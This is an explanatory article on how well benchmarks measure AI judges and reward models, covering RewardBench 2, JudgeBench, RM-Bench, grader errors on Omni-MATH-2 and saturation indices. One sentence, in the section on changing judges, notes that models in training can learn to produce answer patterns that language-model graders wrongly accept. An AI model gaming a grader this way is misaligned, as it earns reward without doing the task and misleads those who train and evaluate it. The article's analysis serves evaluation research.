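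In one question, the user gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The correct answer is acute and scalene. All three wrong answers call it obtuse, and two of them state that 80° is greater than 90°. Questions from real people can be quite easy, and the method for making the answer key excludes some of the hardest ones. If most of the eight models get a question wrong in the same way, the provisional key is also wrong, and the question survives only if the person checking it notices the error. A judge much stronger than those models, which date from 2024 or earlier, should be able to solve nearly everything in this section of the benchmark.

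Each item in RewardBench 2 has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, except in the ties domain, which has its own scoring. A judge has to put the correct answer first, so guessing gives 25%. Language models can either choose the best of the four or rate each answer from 1 to 10, and RewardBench 2 reports whichever method works better for each model. When the correct answer shares the top rating with one other, the judge gets half a point, whereas RewardMATH counts a tie as a failure.

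The new scoring rule could account for the entire drop of about 20 points from the original RewardBench, so the drop alone doesn't show that the new questions are harder. RewardBench 2 lists both scores for 17 reward models that its team trained. Excluding three deliberately trained on reversed labels, these models average 82.9% on RewardBench and 63.8% on RewardBench 2. A judge with an independent 82.9% chance of beating each wrong answer would beat three of them 57% of the time. The actual average is higher, presumably because errors cluster on the same questions.

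The order of these 14 reward models also changed little. Their listed scores on the two sets have a correlation of about 0.9. The correlation was weaker for models from other developers, and the team suspects that some of these had been tuned to the first RewardBench. If so, the new prompts corrected a distortion among outside models that lower scores alone would not have revealed.

RewardBench 2 usually takes its wrong answers from a mixture of models, which Tan and colleagues had rejected. A judge could therefore score somewhat higher by recognising a strong model's writing. The team also had reward models rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to place answers from its own base model, or from that model's close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. Taking answers from many models spreads this bias across judges, whereas taking them all from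 one model would favour one family of judges. For the precise-instruction items, however, the team took all four answers from the same model, because one answer might follow the instruction while another was better written.

### Math without code

*RewardBench 2* explains the purpose of each of its six domains but not why it leaves out code. One plausible reason is that the prompts come from chatbot users, who rarely supply unit tests when they ask for code. Someone would have to write tests for each request, and checking a program by hand takes much longer than checking a short math answer. A little code remains in the instruction-following domain, where one possible instruction concerns how to name variables. The math scores also turned out to correlate with how well reward models choose among programs, so a separate code section may have seemed less necessary.

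The overall ranking is a poor guide to choosing a judge for math problems, because math is only one of six equally weighted domains. In the later version of the results table, the leader averages 84.1% overall but scores 77.6% on math, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5% but scores 89.8% on math. The leader missed 41 of the 183 math questions and Gemini about 19, a gap too wide to be luck. But Gemini's 12-point lead in math adds only 2 points to its average, and the leader more than makes that up in the other domains.

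Even the math scores depend heavily on how the test is run. In the first version of the table, a May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.4% on math, far below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 81.1%. A later version of Pro scored 36 points higher than the preview. Models don't usually improve that much at grading ordinary math between a preview and a later version, so a change in the prompt or in how the model's answers were handled probably explains most of the difference.

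Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, leaves at most 19 questions of headroom in the math section of RewardBench 2. An average in the mid-80s across the whole set overstates the headroom in math. Stanford's AIMS Lab, which keeps a database of test sets, lists both JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 as not saturated, but it rates each set only as a whole and states no criterion.

### How fast the three sets lost headroom

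The sets have different chance levels and release dates, so comparing their top scores doesn't show which one is saturating fastest. It is better to follow the same judges across all three. The table does this for two pairs, each with an older and a newer judge, and the rows in between show what share of the older judge's errors the newer one avoids. The two Skywork reward models share a base model. The older Skywork model's scores come from Tan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and the first results table of RewardBench 2. All the other scores come from Chen and colleagues.

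| Judge | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.3 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| *Reduction in errors* | *47%* | *76%* | *41%* |
| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 73.1 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.8 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| *Reduction in errors* | *52%* | *62%* | *46%* |

The percentage reduction in errors doesn't depend on the chance level, because rescaling the scores so that guessing gives 0 multiplies the old and new error rates by the same factor. In both comparisons, RM-Bench lost the most headroom and RewardBench 2 the least. The GPT-4o comparison is somewhat unfair because GPT-4o wrote the answers in RM-Bench and most or all of those in JudgeBench, so it starts from an unusually low score on those two sets. The Skywork comparison doesn't have this problem, but its newer scores come from the developer.

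Progress also varies with the base model. The version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Qwen3-8B scored 73.4% on JudgeBench, 82.6% on RM-Bench and 78.2% on RewardBench 2. The Llama version scored about 6 points higher on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, and 10 points higher on RM-Bench.

Tools have made less difference here than the results on contest programs would suggest. Xu and colleagues trained a judge, also based on Qwen3-8B, to run its own checks. Chen and colleagues report that it scores 72.0% on JudgeBench and 83.7% on RM-Bench, about the same as the Skywork version, which doesn't run anything. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a Python interpreter without further instructions, its score fell by about a point on JudgeBench and RM-Bench and rose by 1.6 points on RewardBench 2. Most of these items aren't about code, and an interpreter is little help with knowledge questions.

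Judges with similar scores on one test set can score very differently on another. RM-R1 and RRM, two 32-billion-parameter models trained to reason before judging, score 83.9% and 85.4% on RM-Bench but 56.1% and 76.0% on JudgeBench. Chen and colleagues ran RM-R1 on JudgeBench themselves but took RRM's score from its developers, so part of the gap may come from differences in how the two models were tested.

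Differences in set-up can change scores substantially. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists 79.7% on RewardBench 2 for what appears to be version 0.2 of the older Skywork model, while the first results table of RewardBench 2 gives 71.7%. This 8-point gap is almost as large as the 11-point gap between the old and new Skywork models in the table above. *Beyond Length Scaling* also lists the older model at 93.9% on the original RewardBench and 72.4% on RM-Bench, so a reward model near the top of the old set could still have plenty of room to improve on a newer one.

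Small judges still have a lot of room to improve on RewardBench 2. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), several set-ups with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged between 48% and 56% on five of the benchmark's domains, compared with 72% to 79% on the original RewardBench. It is harder to tell how much room the best judges have, because Chen and colleagues' table includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, but none of the leading closed models of 2026. Those models would probably score higher than any in the table, so the room for improvement on all three sets is likely smaller than the published scores suggest.

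### Which design choices have lasted

Taking both answers in a pair from the same model has stopped judges from using style as a shortcut, as Tan and colleagues intended, but it has not kept the test sets hard. JudgeBench and RM-Bench both use pairs written by GPT-4o, yet the new Skywork model has an error rate of 20% on JudgeBench and 7% on RM-Bench. Within JudgeBench, o3-mini made no errors on code questions and 50 on knowledge questions. Since GPT-4o wrote all these answers, the difficulty of the questions explains the differences better than authorship does.

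The style controls in RM-Bench instead show developers whether a reward model prefers long or formatted answers, and by how much. The gap between scores on easy and hard comparisons will still reveal this bias when judges have improved so much that their average scores are barely informative. But developers can train the bias away, and the style controls don't make the underlying problems harder.

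There is some evidence that new prompts slow the loss of headroom. RM-Bench reuses public problems and lost the most headroom, while RewardBench 2 uses mostly unpublished prompts and lost the least. But o3-mini still solved JudgeBench's whole coding section, even though the questions were recent contest problems chosen to avoid contamination. New problems prevent a judge from relying on memory, but a capable judge can still work out the answers.

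The effect of one-of-four scoring is harder to assess. A strong judge can make up to three times as many mistakes when it must compare the correct answer with three wrong ones instead of one. If it prefers each wrong answer to the correct one 2% of the time, 183 ordinary pairs would produce about 4 errors, and 183 items with three wrong answers each could produce about 11. The extra errors allow a finer comparison of judges without adding questions. The benefit shrinks if the judge fails on the same few questions whichever wrong answers it sees, as happened on RewardMATH.

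RewardBench 2 changed the prompts, the writers, the domains and the scoring, and it has been public for only about a year and a half. Its slower decline could come from any of these changes, including the domains unrelated to math. Most of the leading models scored below 50% on instruction following in the first results table, which keeps their average down however well they do on math. Published scores by domain for the newest judges would help separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues' comparison gives only one number for each set.

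## Omni-MATH-2: when the judge's own errors set the ceiling

In the test sets covered so far, researchers score the judge on how it compares answers. Most math benchmarks instead test the models that solve the problems, and a judge only marks each answer right or wrong, so its mistakes directly affect the models' scores. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) graded the same olympiad answers with two judges and got two different rankings of the models. They conclude that a benchmark can look saturated because the judge fails to recognise further correct answers. Their data support this for a small, cheap judge, but a stronger judge removed much of the problem.

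### Marking one answer against a reference

The problems come from *Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024), which collected 4,428 competition problems from contest pages and a problem-solving forum. The judge sees a problem, a reference answer and a model's solution, and decides whether the model's final answer means the same as the reference. It doesn't have to solve the problem, and the prompt states that the reference answer is always correct.

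A simple program could grade the answers if every answer were a number. In a random sample of 200 problems, Gao and colleagues found that rules could easily extract only 74% of the answers. The rest were functions, sets of several formulas, or text. They also graded answers from OpenAI's o1-mini with both a rule-based checker and GPT-4o. The checker rejected 545 answers that GPT-4o accepted, 12% of the set, and accepted 66 that GPT-4o rejected.

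To make grading cheaper, Gao and colleagues trained Omni-Judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts. On 100 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders on 98 and Omni-Judge on 86. Despite its errors, Omni-Judge ranked the tested models in the same order as GPT-4o. Getting the order right was not very hard in 2024, when the models' scores ranged from below 20% to 61%.

### What the audit removed

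Before testing the judges, Ballon and colleagues cleaned the problems. A mathematician read all 4,428 twice, restoring missing figures and information where possible. The team edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for grading against a reference answer, leaving 4,181. Of the 247, 115 ask for a proof, 61 involve an image, 54 ask for an estimate, and 25 are empty, duplicated or otherwise unusable. Some have more than one tag.

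Sensible answers to these problems often earn no credit. On 28 of the image problems, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the information to solve them, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On one estimation problem, GPT-5 gave 143,498 where the exact count is 130,348. That answer would earn 18.4 out of 25 points under the contest's formula, but Omni-Judge gave it no credit.

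One problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears nowhere in the problems of a November 2023 contest. GPT-5 correctly answered 22. Nobody could work that out without the question papers, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training.

### Two judges, two rankings

Five models then answered the 4,181 remaining problems, and both judges graded the answers. The table shows the percentage that each judge marked correct.

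| Model | Graded by GPT-5 mini | Graded by Omni-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.0 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 74.9 |

With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Gemini leads Kimi by 3 points. With Omni-Judge, Kimi leads and Gemini is third, more than 3 points behind Kimi. The 95% margins of error are only about 1 point, so luck in the choice of problems doesn't explain either lead. Adding more problems of the same kind would shrink the margins of error but not the disagreement between the two rankings.

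The gap between the judges was widest on the hardest quarter of the problems for all five models. By subject, it was widest in calculus, then algebra. Hard problems probably more often have answers that can be written in several ways. They may also have more faulty reference answers, which Ballon and colleagues did not check systematically.

### The 338 disagreements

Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, about 8% of the set, but GPT-5's scores under the two judges differ by only 1 point because most of the disagreements cancelled out. The totals imply that Omni-Judge rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

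Two mathematicians examined 100 of the disagreements. They traced 14 to errors in the data: 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers and 3 badly posed problems. Of the others, they attributed 81 to errors by Omni-Judge and 3 to errors by GPT-5 mini, so Omni-Judge accounted for 96.4% of those 84.

That figure covers only the answers on which the judges disagreed. If the sample is representative of all 338 disagreements, Omni-Judge made about 274 errors in them, which is 6.5% of its 4,181 verdicts. Any mistakes that both judges made would add to this. The 6.5% is less than half the 14% error rate that Gao and colleagues measured on their 100 answers. Omni-Judge doesn't seem to have got worse since 2024, but the models' scores are now closer together, so errors that were once too small to affect their ranking can now change it.

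In most of its errors, 75 in the sample, Omni-Judge misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. In one case, the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5's was (3 + √93)/6. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer, although the two differ only in how the fractions are written.

Other cases need real mathematics. In one, the judge had to decide whether these two formulas agree for every positive integer *n*:

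⌈*n*(*n* + 1)/3⌉  and  Σ min(*n* + 1 − *i*, 2*i* − 1), summed over *i* = 1, …, *n*

The brackets in the first formula mean rounding up. For *n* = 4, the first formula rounds 20/3 up to 7, and the second gives 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7. To show that they always agree, note that 2*i* − 1 is the smaller of the two terms, or equal to the other, as long as *i* is at most (*n* + 2)/3. Let *k* be the whole part of (*n* + 2)/3. The first *k* terms are then the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, which add up to *k*². The other terms count down from *n* − *k* to 1, so the whole sum is

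*k*² + (*n* − *k*)(*n* − *k* + 1)/2

Every *n* equals 3*k*, 3*k* − 1 or 3*k* − 2. If *n* is 3*k* or 3*k* − 1, the sum simplifies to *n*(*n* + 1)/3, which is already an integer. If *n* is 3*k* − 2, the sum is 3*k*² − 3*k* + 1, and *n*(*n* + 1)/3 is 1/3 less than that, so rounding it up gives the sum.

GPT-5 mini correctly accepted the answer. The mathematicians confirmed the equivalence with help from a panel of language models. A judge could have gathered good evidence by trying small values of *n*, but *n* = 5 and *n* = 6 would not have been enough. The first formula gives the right result at both values even without the rounding, so a judge that tested only those two would not catch an answer that left the rounding out.

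Mathematics alone cannot settle some disputes. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact calculation but may count as the same in an applied problem. On four test sets of this kind of marking, the rule-based checker Math-Verify averaged 65.8%, GPT-5.4-Mini averaged 91.0%, and their own combination of that model with learned rules reached 93.1%. Whole-number answers are much easier to grade. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a study using Korean exam problems, GPT-5's verdicts matched a rule-based checker's on 99.31% of about 70,000 whole-number answers that the checker could read.

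### How the errors create a ceiling

Suppose the judge accepts a correct answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. A model that answers a share *a* of the problems correctly can then expect a score of

*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

A perfect model scores *t*, so *t* is the ceiling. If we treat GPT-5 mini's verdicts as correct, the counts above give Omni-Judge a *t* of 94.6% and an *f* of 22.7% on GPT-5's answers. For models that write their answers like GPT-5, the ceiling would therefore be about 95%, and each extra point of real accuracy would add only about 0.7 points to the score.

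If the judge's error rates were the same for every model, the scores would be closer together but the order would not change, because the expected score rises with *a* whenever *t* is larger than *f*. The order can change only if the error rates depend on which model wrote the answer. If *f* is 22.7% for all the models, the table implies that Omni-Judge accepts about 97% of Kimi's correct answers but only 90% of Gemini's. A model that solved every problem but wrote like Gemini would then score 90%.

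It isn't clear why Gemini's answers fared so badly. The way it writes final answers may differ more from the references. Long solutions may also not have fit, because Ballon and colleagues ran Omni-Judge with a limit of 4,096 tokens for the prompt and the answer together.

Omni-Judge scores weak models too high. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 Omni-MATH problems, three times each. The model scored 16.7% under a grading method based on a recent Gemini model and 35.6% under Omni-Judge. With the rates estimated from GPT-5's answers, the formula predicts 35% under Omni-Judge. The close match is partly luck, because the formula also predicts that the two graders would agree about 80% of the time, and they agreed only 70.5% of the time. But an inflated score makes sense,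 since a weak model produces many wrong answers for Omni-Judge to accept by mistake.

### Does changing the judge usually change the order?

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found a similar effect on a much larger scale. Its leaderboard included a test of 1,324 hard problems from the MATH benchmark, graded by a rule-based checker that required each answer to be in a fixed sentence. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company regraded all 3,751 submitted models with a better checker. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, but DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models usually put the final answer in a box that the old checker couldn't parse. The regrading substantially changed the top 20 in math.

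This case fits the explanation that rankings change when a judge's errors depend on how a model writes. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* adds that rule-based checkers harm training by rejecting correct answers in unfamiliar formats, and that this harm grows as the model being trained gets stronger. Language models grade more accurately, but they wrongly accept certain patterns, which a model in training can learn to produce.

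Rankings were stable in other comparisons. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 verdicts by each of three judges on GSM8K answers. Gemma-2-27b wrongly accepted 15 answers and GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10, all because of units, yet the two agreed on which models were better. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2% on a set of hard math problems, depending on the judge, but it stayed ahead of the other two models with every judge. A model can keep a large lead when its score changes by 10 points if the judge is about equally harsh on all models. In Omni-MATH-2, the leads were about 3 points, and Omni-Judge's errors affected some models more than others.

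### When the reference answer is wrong

One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 gave an infinite family that also contains (9, 2), which works because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 81 + 4 = 85. GPT-5 mini correctly identified that the two answers differ and marked GPT-5's wrong, as its instructions required. Omni-Judge marked GPT-5's answer right, but only because it incorrectly classified the two answers as equivalent.

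A judge that follows instructions more carefully does worse on such problems, much as Findeis and colleagues' agent lost credit on two mislabelled GSM8K pairs. Of the 14 disagreements that involved errors in the data, GPT-5 mini gave the mathematically wrong verdict in 9 and Omni-Judge in 5. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) deliberately tested this deference by giving five recent models false solutions to physics questions. The models often gave correct student answers almost no marks, although the ranking of the answers was less affected than the marks.

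The sample of disagreements can't show how common faulty references are. When a reference is wrong and GPT-5 is right, both judges will usually reject GPT-5's answer, so the case doesn't enter the sample. Scaling up the 14 known cases gives about 47 problems with data errors, or 1.1% of the set, which should be treated as a minimum. These errors would keep the ceiling below 100% even if the judge never misjudged equivalence.

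### Is Omni-MATH-2 full?

On the 4,181 cleaned problems, Ballon and colleagues checked disagreements by hand only for GPT-5's answers, and the two judges gave GPT-5 almost the same score. Their sample therefore can't explain the 6.5-point gap between the judges' scores for Gemini, which did most to change the ranking. A similar sample of Gemini's answers would be worth checking. They also compared only two judges, and note that they can't claim GPT-5 mini is universally correct.

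The evidence also doesn't fully support the claim that benchmarks saturate when the model gets smarter than the judge. GPT-5 mini is a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, yet the mathematicians faulted it in only 3 of the 84 disagreements with sound data. Marking an answer against a reference usually takes less mathematics than finding the answer, because the judge only needs to recognise whether the two are equivalent, though Omni-Judge often lacked the mathematics to do this.

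The benchmark was not saturated under the better judge, GPT-5 mini, either. It rejected about 421 of Gemini 3 Pro's answers, far more than the known data errors can explain, and Gemini's lead over Kimi was clear. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a study of models that review each other's solutions, still describes the cleaned set as far from saturated. But the five models compared date from 2025, and a newer model could come much closer to the limit set by the remaining faulty references.

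## Signs that a set no longer separates judges

The best models can become hard to tell apart well below 100%, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, warns against using any fixed score as the threshold for saturation. Researchers still often call a test set saturated simply because the top scores look high. Akhtar and colleagues instead compare the gap between the top scores with the statistical noise. By this measure, they found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, but their rating of any single benchmark depends heavily on a parameter they chose. Anyone who has the judges' verdicts on each pair can learn more from a few simple counts.

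### The saturation index

The index requires only a leaderboard and the number of items in the test. Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores and compare the first, *s*₁, with the fifth, *s*₅, both written as fractions. They then estimate the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap could vary by luck:

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*ₑ], where *n*ₑ = *n*^0.5

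The textbook formula divides by *n*, the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n* because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. Dividing by the full *n* would give the largest benchmarks almost no estimated noise, so they would rarely look saturated.

The next step divides the gap by its standard error, and the last one turns the result into an index between 0 and 1:

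*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues divide it into five bands: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

MATH500, the source of RewardBench's math problems, has an index of 0.92. OpenAI's o3 leads with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 is fifth with 98.2%. This one-point gap is smaller than the standard error of 3.4 points, so *R* is only 0.30.

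### How one exponent changes the verdict

In an invented set of 164 coding pairs, as many as RewardBench has in each language, the best judge scores 99% and the fifth 97%, a difference of about three pairs. The formula uses the square root of 164, about 12.8, as the number of pairs, which gives a standard error of 5.5 points, an *R* of 0.36 and a high index of 0.88. With the same judges and all 164 pairs counted, the standard error is 1.5 points, *R* is 1.30 and the index is low, at 0.19.

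The table compares the two versions for this set and for five real benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues describe in detail. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard expert questions. The last column is a new calculation from Akhtar and colleagues' figures.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with √*n* | Index with full *n* |
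|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge set | 164 | 2.0 | 0.88 (high) | 0.19 (low) |
| MATH500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.01 (very low) |

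Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity. With the full *n*, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same band. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9. They report that most benchmarks that changed band moved to a neighbouring one, but three of the five real benchmarks in the table move further. The index is therefore reasonable for showing that MATH500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, but poor for labelling a single set.

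The names of the bands can also mislead. Akhtar and colleagues treat two scores as statistically alike if the gap is at most 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. By this test, the first and fifth models are alike across nearly the whole "low" band. They are also alike on the invented set, because *R* is below 1.96 with either version of *n*.

The index also ignores the scores between first and fifth place. If four judges tie and the fifth is much weaker, the index is low even though nobody can rank the top four. Conversely, if the top five are near-copies of one reward model, the test set will look saturated until someone submits a different kind of judge.

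### What the 60 benchmarks show

Of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation, 14 were very high. With the full *n* there would be fewer, because a larger *n* can only lower the index. RewardBench is the only one of the 60 benchmarks designed to test judges. The others include GSM8K and HumanEval, the original Python version of the problems in RewardBench's code pairs.

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the benchmark properties together, age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend is not statistically significant by itself. The researchers suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test, but they can't establish the cause from their data.

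Part of the effect of set size is built into the index, because adding pairs reduces the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap between judges. Using more pairs still helps, since a larger set can detect smaller differences.

Private benchmarks were not visibly less saturated than public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues' slides from June 2026 list private test sets first among the things that do not prevent saturation. Four private benchmarks and 56 public ones are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion, but it is plausible because a capable model can solve problems it has never seen. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, but those written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

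Regularly adding new material doesn't guarantee protection either. LiveBench, which supplied JudgeBench's reasoning and math questions, does this and still has an index of 0.99. Its best score was only about 79%, so scores had stagnated below the maximum.

### Headroom counted in pairs

The simplest check is to count how many more pairs the best judge could get right. This is the ceiling minus the judge's agreement rate, multiplied by the number of pairs. In the invented set, it is about two pairs if all the labels are correct.

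*SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) shows why this count matters. Its test has 47 tasks in which an AI agent makes plans that fit a user's preferences. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's by only 0.002. Claude already had perfect scores on 35 of the tasks, so it could improve on at most 12.

Shah also calculated the smallest improvement that the test could reliably detect for each model. Claude's thresholds were the lowest because scores at the ceiling hardly vary. A low threshold normally suggests precise measurement, but it can also be a symptom of saturation. Shah considers the number of tasks with perfect scores more informative for Claude.

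An overall score can also hide where judges still have room to improve. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 judges whether AI agents had completed tasks on computers and phones. The leading judges looked adequate on the full set of 1,019 recordings, but on a subset of 284 hard ones, the best judge scored below 70% and the average was 52%. Human annotators had disagreed on most of the hard recordings. Two senior reviewers settled those cases together, but some of the labels may still be debatable.

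### Pairs that every judge gets right

If every judge gets a pair right, or every judge gets it wrong, the pair can't affect their order. Counting how many judges chose correctly on each pair shows which pairs these are. If ten judges all get the same 460 of 500 pairs right and the same 5 wrong, the other 35 pairs determine the whole ranking.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 60 judge designs, built from ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design was given the verified solutions and marked 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam as correct or incorrect. All 60 designs gave the same verdict on 429 answers (71.5%), and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124. Agreement was below 90% on only the remaining 47. The designs' accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

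But the judges supplied most of the labels. Whenever at least 90% of the designs agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct, and they resolved only the other 47 items by hand. Every design automatically counts as right on the 429 unanimous items, so the study can't detect a mistake that all 60 made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that this weakens their accuracy results.

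On some tasks, judges often get the same items wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labeled each item. On 1,000 items, all nine models were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had made the same number of errors independently, all nine would have been right on only about 29 items and wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time.

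To express this overlap as a number of independent votes, Kohli uses the same formula that discounted RewardBench's six language versions:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes; on pairs from RewardBench, it was equivalent to 2.0. The 90.9% figure doesn't apply when judges can see a solution, because marking is then easier and less open to interpretation. But agreement among many judges is still weaker evidence for a label than agreement among the same number of independent judges would be.

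Labels from unit tests or an answer key avoid this circularity. The share of pairs on which all judges agree still depends on which judges are included, since one weak judge can lower it sharply and several versions of the same model can raise it. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 come with 100 and 174 reward models as judges. Groups this large include weak models that would break unanimity on many easy pairs, so it makes more sense to count only judges near the top of the ranking.

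Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite kinds of mistakes. On the 124 items with near-agreement, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. A set like this may no longer separate judges by accuracy but still show which ones are too lenient.

### A cheap judge near the top

Rules that always pick the longer answer or always pick the shorter one are easy to test. If either rule scores close to the best judges, the set has a shortcut, as RewardBench's math pairs did. The preference data in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) has a milder version of the problem. Always picking the longer answer would match the chosen answer in 58% of its pairs.

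Even this small imbalance can change a ranking. Suppose judge A gets 95% of the pairs right when the chosen answer is longer but only 60% when it is shorter, while judge B gets 79% in both cases. On a set with a 58–42 split, A scores 80.3% and B scores 79%. If the two kinds of pairs were equally common, A would score 77.5% and rank below B. Reporting the two groups separately, as *Bias Fitting* does, makes the bias visible.

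Testing for length misses a preference for tidy formatting, familiar solutions or one model's phrasing. A small language model is a broader baseline because it can pick up on all of these. But if it scores high, it may be using a shortcut, or the problems may be easy. Rewriting the correct answers in a different style, as Kim and colleagues did, helps to tell which.

### Remaining errors that prove to be label errors

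When the top judges make only a few errors, a person can read them all. The method Vendrow and colleagues used on GSM8K also works for judges, if one inspects every pair that at least one strong judge gets wrong. If hardly any real errors remain, the best judges have reached the ceiling.

One example comes from SVAMP, another set of simple word problems. In this question, you have 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, 28 cookies in all and 86 candies, and must work out how many bags of cookies you have. The answer key gives 2, the number of cookies in each bag. Vendrow and colleagues found that 30 of the 300 SVAMP questions they sampled were mislabelled or badly written.

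They repeated the exercise on parts of fifteen older benchmarks widely regarded as solved. On most of them, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from bad labels or questions. But the rest included real failures, and on most of the cleaned sets no model was perfect.

This method misses any bad item on which all the models agree with the label. In a pairwise set, that can happen when every judge prefers the mislabelled answer because of its style. Checking a random sample of the unanimous pairs helps catch some of these errors. If a careful reader finds no wrong labels among 100 of them, the true error rate among unanimous pairs is probably below 3%.

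### Gaps smaller than a change of prompt

The top judges' scores may differ by less than a single judge's score changes from one prompt to another. Evaluators can check this by running each top judge with several sensible prompts and with the answers in both orders, then comparing the spread in each judge's scores with the gap between judges.

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's marking task, changing the prompt shifted accuracy by 0.4 points on average, while changing the model shifted it by 1.2. On 600 items, that is about two and seven verdicts, so a lead of half a point could easily come from the prompt. Changing the prompt actually reversed 2.5% of verdicts, or about 15, but most of the reversals cancelled out in the accuracy score.

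Some changes have much larger effects. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepts or rejects single answers, and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples in its prompt. Too many "yes" examples made the judge too lenient and raised the measured accuracy of the same answers by 26.8 points on one benchmark. An equal excess of "no" examples had little effect. Nobody has yet shown whether this happens when a judge compares two answers, but swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' scores on CodeJudgeBench by up to 14 points.

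Instability matters most on hard pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were about three times as inconsistent when the two answers were close in quality. These pairs often decide the ranking on a nearly saturated set, so the average inconsistency over all pairs will understate the inconsistency that affects the ranking.

A judge that gives the same verdict in either order can still be wrong. For example, it may always prefer the longer answer. Reward models always pass this order check, even when they judge badly.

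### Mastery or a blunt test

Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a saturated test is valid and the top scores are near its real ceiling, the models may simply have mastered the skill. But scores can also converge because the test has too few items, or covers too little of the skill, to reveal differences that matter in use.

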